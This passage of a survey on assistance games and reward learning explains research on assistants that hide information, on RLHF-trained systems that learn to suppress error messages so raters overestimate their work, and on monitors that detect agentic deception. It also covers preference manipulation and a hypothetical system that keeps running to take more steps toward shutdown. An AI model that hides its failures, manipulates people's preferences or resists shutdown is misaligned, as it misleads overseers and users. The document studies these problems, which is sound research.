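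If the assistant shows the two computers as they are, the person picks the preferred brand, for a utility of 1. The assistant learns nothing about the preferred type, so its later choice is right half the time and worth 5 on average, for a total of 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant instead labels one computer as a GPU machine, the person chooses by type. They get the preferred brand only half the time, but the assistant learns which type they prefer, and the average total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

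The assistant could avoid this if the two had agreed on a code, such as picking the first computer to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs". That also yields 10.5, with honest labels. But few people would give up their preferred brand to follow a code. Emmons and colleagues therefore consider a naive person, who takes whatever is worth most to them immediately when a choice can't change the state of the world. In this example, every optimal pair of policies with a naive person involves interference by both definitions.

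Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the person has the missing information. If both can send messages, the person can state the preference, and some optimal pair of policies needs neither interference nor a code. Asking the person would also work here, but Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant that makes so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden.

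The earlier concern was that an assistant might tamper with its own inputs, but here it falsifies the person's inputs to make its own more informative.

### Hiding things to prevent mistakes

The third incentive can arise even if neither player has private information. Suppose a person has to run a command with one of two options. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which option is better. With the summary, the better option has an expected utility of 4.

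A perfectly rational person picks the better option either way, so both pages are worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 makes more mistakes when the two options are close:

| What the person sees | Chance of picking the better option | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full page, better option worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Full page, better option worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full page, average of the two | 86.5% | 3.86 |
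| Summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The summary is slightly better because it hides that the choice sometimes matters little, so the person is equally careful every time. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long page is also easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the page's length.

They prove that for any positive β there is a game in which the assistant should interfere for this reason. But a less rational person should sometimes be told more. With the same payoffs and β = 0.1, the full page yields 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because a very erratic person gains more from seeing large differences. At β = 5 the summary is better, but only by 0.003. In general, extra information about a single decision does no harm if β is low enough, but it hurts if β is high enough and the information reveals only how much better the best action is, never changing which action is best.

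The three incentives respond differently to the obvious remedies:

| Why the assistant interferes | If the person plays optimally | If the players can communicate freely |
|---|---|---|
| To share what it knows | Single actions may still have to interfere | No need to interfere |
| To learn what the person wants | No need, unless it also has something to share | No need, if messages go both ways |
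| To prevent Boltzmann mistakes | No need | The incentive can remain |

### How much should it hide?

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which interference destroys useful information. Each of five products has two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its utility is the sum of the two. The person sees only the first attribute. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products and can hide any of the products from the person. The person then chooses Boltzmann-rationally among the rest, based on the attribute they can see.

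The assistant does best to hide the products with the lowest second attributes, counting unknown ones as 0.5. Each hidden product improves the average quality of what remains but leaves the person with less choice. For a person who always picks the best product they can see, the average utilities work out as follows:

| Products hidden | Assistant knows none of the second attributes | Assistant knows two | Assistant knows all five |
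|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The simulations, with 30,000 trials per setting, showed the same pattern, in which an assistant with no private information should hide nothing and one that knows more should hide more, up to a point. When the person chose almost at random (β = 0.01) and the assistant knew two attributes, it did best to hide four products, effectively making the choice for the person. The simulations involved no human subjects, and the assistant could not describe the products instead of hiding some.

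### When raters see only part of what happened

In all these examples the assistant hides things for the person's benefit. Training on human ratings, as in RLHF, creates a different motive for hiding things. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters compare two pieces of work but see only part of each. The raters form beliefs about what happened and prefer the one that looks better to them. Standard training treats their choices as if they had seen everything, so the resulting system maximises how good its work looks.

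Suppose a system tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5, a visible failure is worth −3, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody fixes it. Leaving the error messages on has an expected utility of 1, and suppressing them has an expected utility of −0.5. But a rater who sees an empty log doesn't know whether the system hid a failure or never tried, which would be worth 0. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, they value an empty log at −1.2, which is better than a visible failure. They would therefore value suppressing the messages at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.9 on average. The system learns to hide its errors unless raters think a hidden failure is at least 50% likely.

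Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system makes raters overestimate its work by more than the truly best policy would, and gets better ratings as a result. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the system corrects an underestimate of its work but serves the person worse overall. For example, if successful installations leave no message, a sceptical rater may assume the system did nothing, so the system may fill the log with detail that the person would rather not read. If what happened fully determines what raters see, any top-rated policy that isn't truly best must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that isn't top-rated.

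Training a system on human ratings differs from an assistance game both in the objective and in what people know. If raters knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their ratings would on average match the true utility, even if they observed nothing. Optimal pairs of policies in an assistance game depend on the same kind of knowledge, which users of a real assistant don't have.

Training can try to account for the raters' limited view. In four simulated cases, standard training always produced a suboptimal policy, while a learner with an accurate model of what the raters saw and believed chose the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings did not determine which policy was best. When two outcomes always look the same to the rater, such as a success with error messages on and a success with them suppressed,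 a learner can infer only an average of their utilities from the ratings. It could then wrongly treat suppressing error messages as valuable.

Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If a rater praises a robot hand that seems to have grasped a ball but is only in front of it, the learner should treat the praise as approval of grasping the ball, because that is what the rater believed happened. To make this practical, they describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the ball was grasped, instead of complete histories. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all observations vary enough to separate every combination of features that can occur. They suggest using large AI models to represent these beliefs, but have not tested this.

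Another approach is to look at more of what the system did. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to find deception in the full record of a language model's work, and penalise the model when a separate verifier confirms the monitor's finding. In their experiments, this reduced deception more than the best alternative they tried. Even with a fuller view of an interaction, people may misjudge how it will affect them later, and *RLHS* (2025) addresses this problem.

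### Could an observer tell good reasons from bad?

Suppose an assistant removes seven of the ten CUDA versions from the list a person sees. It may have removed the ones that don't work, or it may wrongly believe that the person wants only the newest versions. The remaining list can be the same in both cases. An engineer could check which versions work, but would find it harder to check what the person prefers.

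Looking for interfering actions isn't a reliable test for harm either. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of interference flags some harmless actions, such as hiding a fact the person already knows. It can also miss harmful ones. For example, an assistant that can't show two facts at once doesn't count as interfering if it replaces useful news with something the person already knows.

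These results suggest testing whether an assistant still hides information when it and the person can easily exchange messages and understand each other. Under those conditions, it doesn't need to hide anything to share what it knows or to learn what the person wants. If it still does, it may be compensating for human error or pursuing the wrong goal. The hiding may also be harmless, because the theorems guarantee only that some optimal policy avoids interference, not that every optimal policy does.

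Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when interference occurs and letting them override it. In the CUDA example, the assistant could show the three working versions with a note that it has hidden seven incompatible ones, and a button to reveal them. The note and button barely inconvenience the user when the assistant is right. The button matters more when the assistant is wrong, because its filtering can keep it from discovering the mistake. If it believes that the person wants only new versions and shows only those, someone who would have preferred an old one has to pick a new one, and the assistant never sees the choice that would have corrected it.

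## What goes wrong when the assistant misunderstands the person?

An assistant that hides old versions of CUDA from someone who wants them is wrong about one preference. If an assistant is wrong about how preferences lead to actions, it will misinterpret everything the person does. Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot made this kind of mistake when it assumed people were teaching it when they weren't. An assistant may also wrongly assume that people know what they like, understand how the world works, or plan far ahead.

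### The same orders from opposite clerks

Suppose a clerk orders A every time. Here are three explanations:

| How the clerk chooses | A box of A is worth | A box of B is worth | Ten more boxes of A are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best option | 1 | −1 | 10 |
| Always the worst option | −1 | 1 | −10 |
| Always A, out of habit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three predict the log perfectly, so their odds never change, however many orders the assistant sees.

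The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry. It uses only the product of β and Q, so a clerk with β = 1 is as likely to take each action as a clerk with β = −1 and the opposite utilities. A negative β describes someone who favours worse options. Researchers assume that β is positive, which is surely right for nearly everyone, but an assistant couldn't learn this from behaviour alone.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even an assistant that could predict everything a person would do in every situation couldn't rule out any utility function. The paper models a person as a utility function R and a planner p, which turns any utility function into a policy. An assistant that knows the person's policy π can only look for pairs with p(R) = π. Every utility function belongs to such a pair, because one possible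 planner outputs π whatever R is.

Watching the person in more environments doesn't correct the assistant's misunderstanding of how they choose. Amin and Singh's experiments recover a utility function from someone who acts optimally, but a clerk who always picks the worst option would do so in every environment, and an assistant that assumed the clerk was choosing optimally would still infer the wrong utility function.

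The assistant can't rule out a large loss by being cautious, either. If each box of either medicine could be worth anything from −1 to 1, ordering ten boxes of the wrong one can leave the pharmacy 20 worse off than the best order would have. Ordering nothing can leave it 10 worse off, and no other policy, even a random one, guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that for every policy, there is some utility function under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

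### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the utility function. The habit explanation needs only a program for the behaviour and a utility function that is zero everywhere. Every explanation has to produce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter. Reversing both the planner and the utility function adds only two minus signs, so any explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

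They also argue that the true explanation is longer than the habit one because it has to specify how each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

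The habit explanation contains a complete description of the person's behaviour. The shortest way to write that description might be to start from the person's real goals and biases, though this is a conjecture. If so, the true explanation would be about as short as any other, but its opposite would still be about as short.

Armstrong gives an informal version of the argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. In a note introducing it, Rohin Shah asked whether machine learning could learn people's biases and goals together, and summarised the answer as "Not without more assumptions." Shah pointed out that the proof applies to one measure of simplicity and doesn't clearly extend to the techniques that machine learning uses to keep models simple, but still took the proof as a sign that those techniques wouldn't be enough.

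A reader of the post objected that suitable assumptions are easy to find. The reader argued that when people pick up a knife in the kitchen, they make a sandwich rather than stab themselves, and that this is enough to reject many absurd utility functions, including the exact opposite of the true one. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out many utility functions, but not that the remaining ones are safe. Many wrong utility functions are simpler than the right one, and Armstrong thought that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. Another reader questioned the natural assumption that people's actions serve their goals better than random actions would. If human activity is making a dystopia more likely, an assistant that made that assumption might conclude that people want one.

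Armstrong wasn't arguing for giving up on inverse reinforcement learning. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. An assistant might also learn something from how a person reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. To tell these apart by the steps in her reasoning, the assistant would have to know what each step in her brain means.

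Designers can easily build in the assumption that people generally prefer better options to worse ones. The rest of the human model is harder to get right, so designers need to know how accurate it has to be.

### How accurate does the human model have to be?

Random slips tend to cancel out over many orders, but systematic mistakes keep pushing the assistant toward the same wrong conclusion. Suppose someone has swapped the labels on the terminal's two keys, so that a clerk who wants B keeps ordering A. With β = 1, three orders for A make the assistant 99.8% sure that the clerk wants A.

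*Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example of a person in a grid who heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. In simulations with several kinds of irrationality, wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality impaired the robot's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. When the robot knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes improved its inferences.

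No model of people will ever be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred utility whenever people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but whose utility parameter the assistant gets badly wrong.

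In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are better if θ is near 1, and low numbers are better if θ is near 0. The person follows the Boltzmann formula, except that when θ is below 0.001 they are a billion times more drawn to a tiny range of numbers. If that range is near 1 and the assistant sees one choice from it, it infers that θ is near 1 when θ is really near 0. The range is so narrow that the person's behaviour as a whole hardly differs from the formula.

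Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the points an assistant happens to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, if raising the utility of chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not make them switch back. Then

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* is the true one, and D is the average difference between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, measured by KL divergence. The constant c is larger when the choice probabilities change faster with θ. A better model therefore gives a tighter limit on the error. In the stockroom, if the assistant assumes β = 1 but the true value is 0.9, then after many orders it will infer a utility gap of 1.8 between A and B instead of 2.

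But the limit can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also bound D for a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes. With four actions, utilities between −1 and 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, that bound is 720.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. In three grids, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or were too short-sighted, and the error in the inferred utility shrank steadily as the bias did. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program trained to imitate the pooled games stood in for the true human policy. As the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this program, the inferred position of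 the landing pad became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, either how much a goal was worth or where the pad was. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct human model would identify θ uniquely, so they don't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They measure the error in θ, not the harm an assistant would do by acting on it, though they acknowledge that small errors in θ cause large losses in some environments.

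### People with wrong beliefs about the world

The clerk with the swapped keys wants the right thing but has a false belief about what the keys do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to learn such beliefs from behaviour:

1. They watch a person attempt several tasks whose goals are known.
2. They look for a set of beliefs about how the world works under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal.
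3. They use those beliefs to infer what the person is trying to do when the goal is unknown.

The goals in the first step are known, so the method doesn't have to infer goals and beliefs together. It usually needs more than one task, because a person's behaviour on a single task would also fit the belief that every action leads straight to the goal.

In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues scrambled the controls, so that pressing "left" might move the person down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the simulated person knew about the scrambling, failed to recover the utilities. It succeeded once it used the beliefs learned by the new method. Learning beliefs and utilities at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the new method.

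Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, 45 games with help and 45 without, in varying order. The belief that best explained their play was that the game ran more slowly than it did. When a player pressed a key, the assistant worked out where the spacecraft would have gone in that slower game and chose the action that would take it there in the real one. For each player, it used beliefs learned from earlier players' unassisted games.

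With the assistant's help, the players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less (F(1,11) = 109.58 and 126.33, p < 0.0001 for both). The assistant often changed the players' actions to achieve what they intended. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, while their agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a change that was not statistically significant.

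The study compared this assistant with no assistant. It shows that learning people's beliefs can make an assistant useful, but only the grid simulation measures what is lost when the assistant ignores those beliefs.

### People who are still learning what they like

Chan and colleagues studied the assistive bandit, a game in which the person may not know θ. The person asks for a lever, the robot decides which one to pull, and only the person sees the payout.

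If the person already knows which lever is best and asks for it more often than any other, the robot can pull the most requested lever, and the expected total loss stays finite however long the game lasts. If the person is still learning, the same robot can get stuck on a worse lever. Suppose one lever pays out half the time and another 80% of the time, but the better one pays nothing when the person first tries it. A person who always asks for the lever with the best results so far will go back to the worse one. The robot interprets these requests as a settled preference and keeps pulling that lever, so neither of them learns that the other is better.

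A robot that knows the person is learning can try the levers on their behalf. Chan and colleagues proved that if the person asks most often for the lever with the best average so far, a robot can ensure that the team eventually pulls the best lever almost every time. The robot usually pulls the lever the person has requested most often, and tries each of the others less and less often.

Chan and colleagues trained robots to help several kinds of learner in simulations with four levers and 50 rounds. The numbers below are changes in the average total payout compared with having no robot. Always pulling the best lever would pay 40 on average.

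| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the lever with the best results so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a lever that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each lever as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours levers that might be very good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
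| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that wrongly assumed the person knew what they liked was worse than no robot in four cases out of five. The exception is the strategy in the fourth row. Other researchers have used that strategy to model how people play such games, so this error might hurt real people less than the other rows suggest. The near-optimal learner lost a little even when the robot had the right model, because training found only approximately optimal policies.

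A robot can help even when its model of how a person learns is only roughly correct. The robot trained for the learner in the first row also helped the next three. But the robot trained for the near-optimal learner reduced the payout of four of the five, so assuming that people learn very well was also a mistake. All these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues note that the true human policy is unknown.

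For three of the five learners, the robot's estimate of the payouts was worse after five requests than before the first, because it assumed that they already knew the best lever.

### Treating means as ends

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and only wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call health a terminal goal, which Alice wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables an instrumental goal, which she wants because of what it leads to.

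They use a three-state example to show how much harm a small confusion between the two can do. The example could describe a pharmacy. Most days are quiet and worth 0. On each quiet day, there is a 1% chance that the next day will bring an opportunity to import a rare medicine. The paperwork takes a day and is worth −1. The day after, the medicine saves a patient, which is worth 100, and then the pharmacy is quiet again. One cycle lasts 102 days on average and gains 99, so the pharmacy gains 99/102, or about 0.97, per day.

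Suppose an assistant sees that clerks are always keen to do paperwork and wrongly infers that a day of it is worth 5. It then values saving patients at (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03, per day. But it values doing paperwork without ever sending it off at 5 per day, so it does paperwork forever. The true utility is −1 per day, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion as a mixture:

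learned utility = (1 − w) × true utility + w × value

A state's value is the total utility the best policy can expect from that state onwards, compared with the average. In the pharmacy, paperwork has low utility but high value because it leads to a saved patient. A w of just over 2% is enough to make the assistant do paperwork forever. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their example, any fixed w above zero has this effect if the terminal goal is worth enough and the opportunity to reach it is rare enough.

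They also show how an assistant could acquire such a utility function. In a common form of reward learning, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the program treats their choices as judging only the utility collected within each clip. But people may also consider what each clip is likely to lead to. If they do, and the clips show single steps from the same starting point, the program learns the value of each state instead of its utility, given enough comparisons to link all the states. The pharmacy's assistant would then get stuck on paperwork whenever saving a patient was worth more than about 1.01.

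The paper contains no new experiments, and its results about severe harm apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a merely promising state is easy to stay in. They cite an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung. In a hypothetical case, someone wants a system to shut down, and the system learns to value steps towards shutting down. It then has a reason to keep running so it can take more of those steps.

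In an assistance game, the assistant can in principle distinguish what a person wants for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else, because the Q in the Boltzmann formula includes the utility that the person expects later. But the assistant has to know what the person expects. If it doesn't know that Alice thinks vegetables are healthy, it can explain her choice of vegetables only by her taste. The stockroom's own utility function also treats a means as an end, since it values boxes on a shelf, which are only a means of treating patients.

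### When preferences change

An assistance game fixes the person's preferences, θ, before play begins, but real preferences change, and an assistant may be one of the causes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then infer from their purchases that they really like the product.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, an assistant can either leave a person alone or make them act as if they had a different utility function, which the assistant chooses. Afterwards, the person may want the new thing, or may still want the old one and be unable to act on it. The person behaves the same way in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann say that the assistant has overridden the person's preferences if it puts them in a situation where they act badly by their own utility function. This definition separates manipulative adverts from informative ones, but only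 someone who already knows the person's utility function can apply it.

An assistant may choose to replace a person's preference with a new one even if it doubts that the new one counts. Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 6. Giving them a new preference that is easy to satisfy is worth 10 if the new preference counts and 5.9 if only the old one does. If the assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that the new one counts, replacing the preference is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 5.9, or about 6.1. The assistant has a fixed belief about which preferences count and acts on a small chance of a large gain, as in the decision about tampering with the log. This is not influenceable learning, because the assistant isn't steering its own conclusions.

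An assistant could gain by making an irrational person pursue their existing goals perfectly, even without introducing a new preference. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They admit that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

A designer therefore has to decide which preferences should count. Suppose an assistant chooses music for someone who likes opera, and could get them to like pop. An opera lover values a year of opera at 6 and a year of pop at 2. A pop lover values a year of pop at 10.

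| Taste that sets the score | Leave the taste alone | Change it to pop |
|---|---|---|
| The person's taste today | 6 | 2 |
| The person's taste at the time of listening | 6 | 10 |
| Whichever of those two gives the lower score | 6 | 2 |
| The taste the person would have had without the assistant | 6 | 2 |

Only the objective in the second row rewards changing this person's taste. But suppose the person is about to discover jazz without any help, and a year of jazz would score 3 by today's taste and 8 by the new one. A year of opera for someone who still loves it scores 6, so an assistant that scores itself by today's taste, or by the lower of the two scores, would prefer to prevent the discovery.

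The objective in the last row avoids both problems. It resembles the counterfactual reward function that Everitt and colleagues tested, and both require someone to work out what would have happened without the assistant. The objective also gives no credit for introducing people to things they come to love but would never have found alone. Chan and colleagues' robot makes such introductions when it pulls levers the person wouldn't have tried. Their model assumes the payouts were fixed all along, so the robot can only reveal what the person likes. With music, the assistant may be revealing a taste or creating one, and either way the record shows someone who used to choose opera and now chooses pop.

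## Can assistance games be solved for real tasks, and do they fit today's AI systems?

Even if the assistant has a correct model of the person and the person's goal never changes, the assistant still has to calculate what to do. This is easy in the stockroom because the assistant's whole belief about θ is a single number, the probability that patients need A. Most tasks people want help with have far more possible goals.

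### Why the games are hard to compute

Finding the best response to a given human policy means solving a POMDP, so the assistant has to plan over its own beliefs as well as the state of the world. Its beliefs include a probability for every possible goal. If the pharmacy might or might not need each of 100 medicines this week, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals, or about 10³⁰, and no computer can store a probability for each. Planning also gets harder as the number of steps grows, because at every step the assistant has to consider what it could do, how the person might respond, and what it would learn from each response. If each player has ten actions, ten steps can unfold in 10²⁰ ways.

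Laidlaw and colleagues cite proofs from 1987 and 2003 that planning problems of this kind are intractable in general. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, often unrealistic ones such as collecting lemons or gemstones, and larger games have to be solved approximately.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approximation in a game based on Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although the rules usually allow only a small share of them at any moment.

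Here θ is the plan of a house, which the person can see and the assistant can't. A correct change to a block is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −1. The plans come from houses that people built for an earlier study, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant can help in some ways while knowing very little about θ. For example, it can dig the rest of the foundation once the person has outlined it. It needs much more specific knowledge to help with decorations.

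The assistant trains in simulation, with a program playing the person's role. The simulator has access to θ, so it can give the learning algorithm the utility of every step. After training, the assistant has to work without this information, as in the standard assistance game.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then developed their own algorithm, AssistanceZero. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

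| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO has to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions from the same noisy reward. Placing a block that has probability p of being right has an expected utility of p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 50%. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so building loses utility, and PPO soon trains the assistant to stop building before it has learned to predict anything.

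The best PPO variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and gave it extra training in placing the right ones. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached a superhuman level at chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

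- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- a first guess at which of the assistant's own actions are promising
- an estimate of the utility still to come

The first output makes 10⁴⁰⁰ goals manageable by giving ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers, instead of one probability for every possible house. These are enough to estimate a block's utility, because that depends only on what belongs in the block's position. They can't express a link between positions, such as a roof that is either all wood or all stone. But the network updates its predictions after every action, so one wooden block can raise the probability of wood across the whole roof.

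The assistant chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game:

1. From the current history h, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c × P(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average utility that followed this action in earlier simulations, P is the network's first guess, N counts how often the search has been here or tried this action, and c is a constant. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried.
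2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the utility by averaging over the predicted house. If stone has a 70% chance of belonging in some position, placing stone there counts as 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. It continues until it reaches a history it has not simulated before, where it uses the network's estimate of the utility to come.
5. It updates Q for every action along the way and starts again.

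The more often the search has tried an action, the more likely the assistant is to take it. AlphaZero doesn't need the predictions in steps 2 and 3, because the rules of chess determine what follows a move and who has won. In an assistance game, both the person's next action and the utility depend on θ.

The network then learns from the games it has played. The simulator supplies the true house, the person's actual actions and the utility obtained, and the network learns to bring its first guesses closer to the results of the search. The network tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, removing this penalty reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 25% to 18%. An assistant whose network had no memory of earlier moves didn't help at all.

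### Choosing a model of the person

An assistant trained in simulation is useful only if the simulated person behaves like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with help from an experienced player, and compared eight models of human behavior with what these people did. The table shows four of the models. The prediction error is cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable people's real actions were under the model, so lower is better.

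| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player trained with PPO to maximise utility | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Player trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded people | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The first model approximates Boltzmann-rational choice, the usual assumption in this field, and it predicted people's actions least accurately. The imitator predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated, and it built more slowly than people do. The combined model uses an existing method called piKL, which runs a tree search starting from the imitator's predictions, so it tends to choose actions that are both useful and typical of people.

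The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with the other seven. Assistants trained with the two utility maximisers did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best. So the standard human model made the assistant less helpful in this game. The imitator could learn people's mistakes from the 18 recorded sessions, so the researchers didn't need a theory of those mistakes.

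### Does it help real people?

Most AI assistants learn by imitation at some stage, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two imitators for comparison. The first resembled an autocomplete program such as GitHub Copilot. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the builder's next action without seeing the plan, and acted only when it was confident. They made the second by training the first further to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions.

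A simulated person working alone needed 245 block changes. The autocomplete assistant reduced this to 240, the copy of the experienced player to 241, and AssistanceZero to 179. The copy of the experienced player had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, far less than chatbot companies collect. The researchers did not test full RLHF because raters would have had to compare single moves, and it is hard to judge whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

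In a study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05).

The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of that row. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, but it is what an assistant should do if it treats the person's actions as evidence about the plan.

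### How close to the best result can a learner get?

Success in one game doesn't show how well assistants can do in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove limits for a repeated game in which the two players have to learn to understand each other as they play. θ can differ from round to round, and the assistant learns each round's utility, a number between 0 and 1.

Assistance regret measures how far they fall short:

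regret = α × (total utility of the best pair of policies) − (total utility achieved)

The best pair is the one the players would have chosen if they had known every θ in advance. The players have to achieve at least a fraction α of that pair's utility, so α = 1 requires them to match it.

For example, a clerk has two keys that do nothing except send a signal to the assistant. There are six equally common kinds of patient, and the assistant can send one of three kits:

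| Kit | Kinds of patient it treats |
|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 2, 5 |
| Z | 3, 4, 6 |

The assistant can link each key to one kit, so the players need the two kits that together treat the most patients. Y and Z together treat everyone. A simple method that starts with the most useful single kit would choose X and then add Y or Z, a pair that treats five patients in six.

Checking every pair is easy with three kits, but with 100 keys and 1,000 kits there are far too many combinations to check. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best result is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that assistance games include this problem. Therefore, no efficient algorithm can make its average regret shrink at a reasonable rate for any α above 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge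 class of problems that experts believe to be hard.

They also give efficient algorithms that reach the 63% standard. After T rounds, regret is at most roughly proportional to T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round halves each time the number of rounds grows 16-fold. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing new policies, regret grows only as √T, and the average shortfall halves with each fourfold increase in rounds. No algorithm can improve on the √T rate by more than logarithmic factors.

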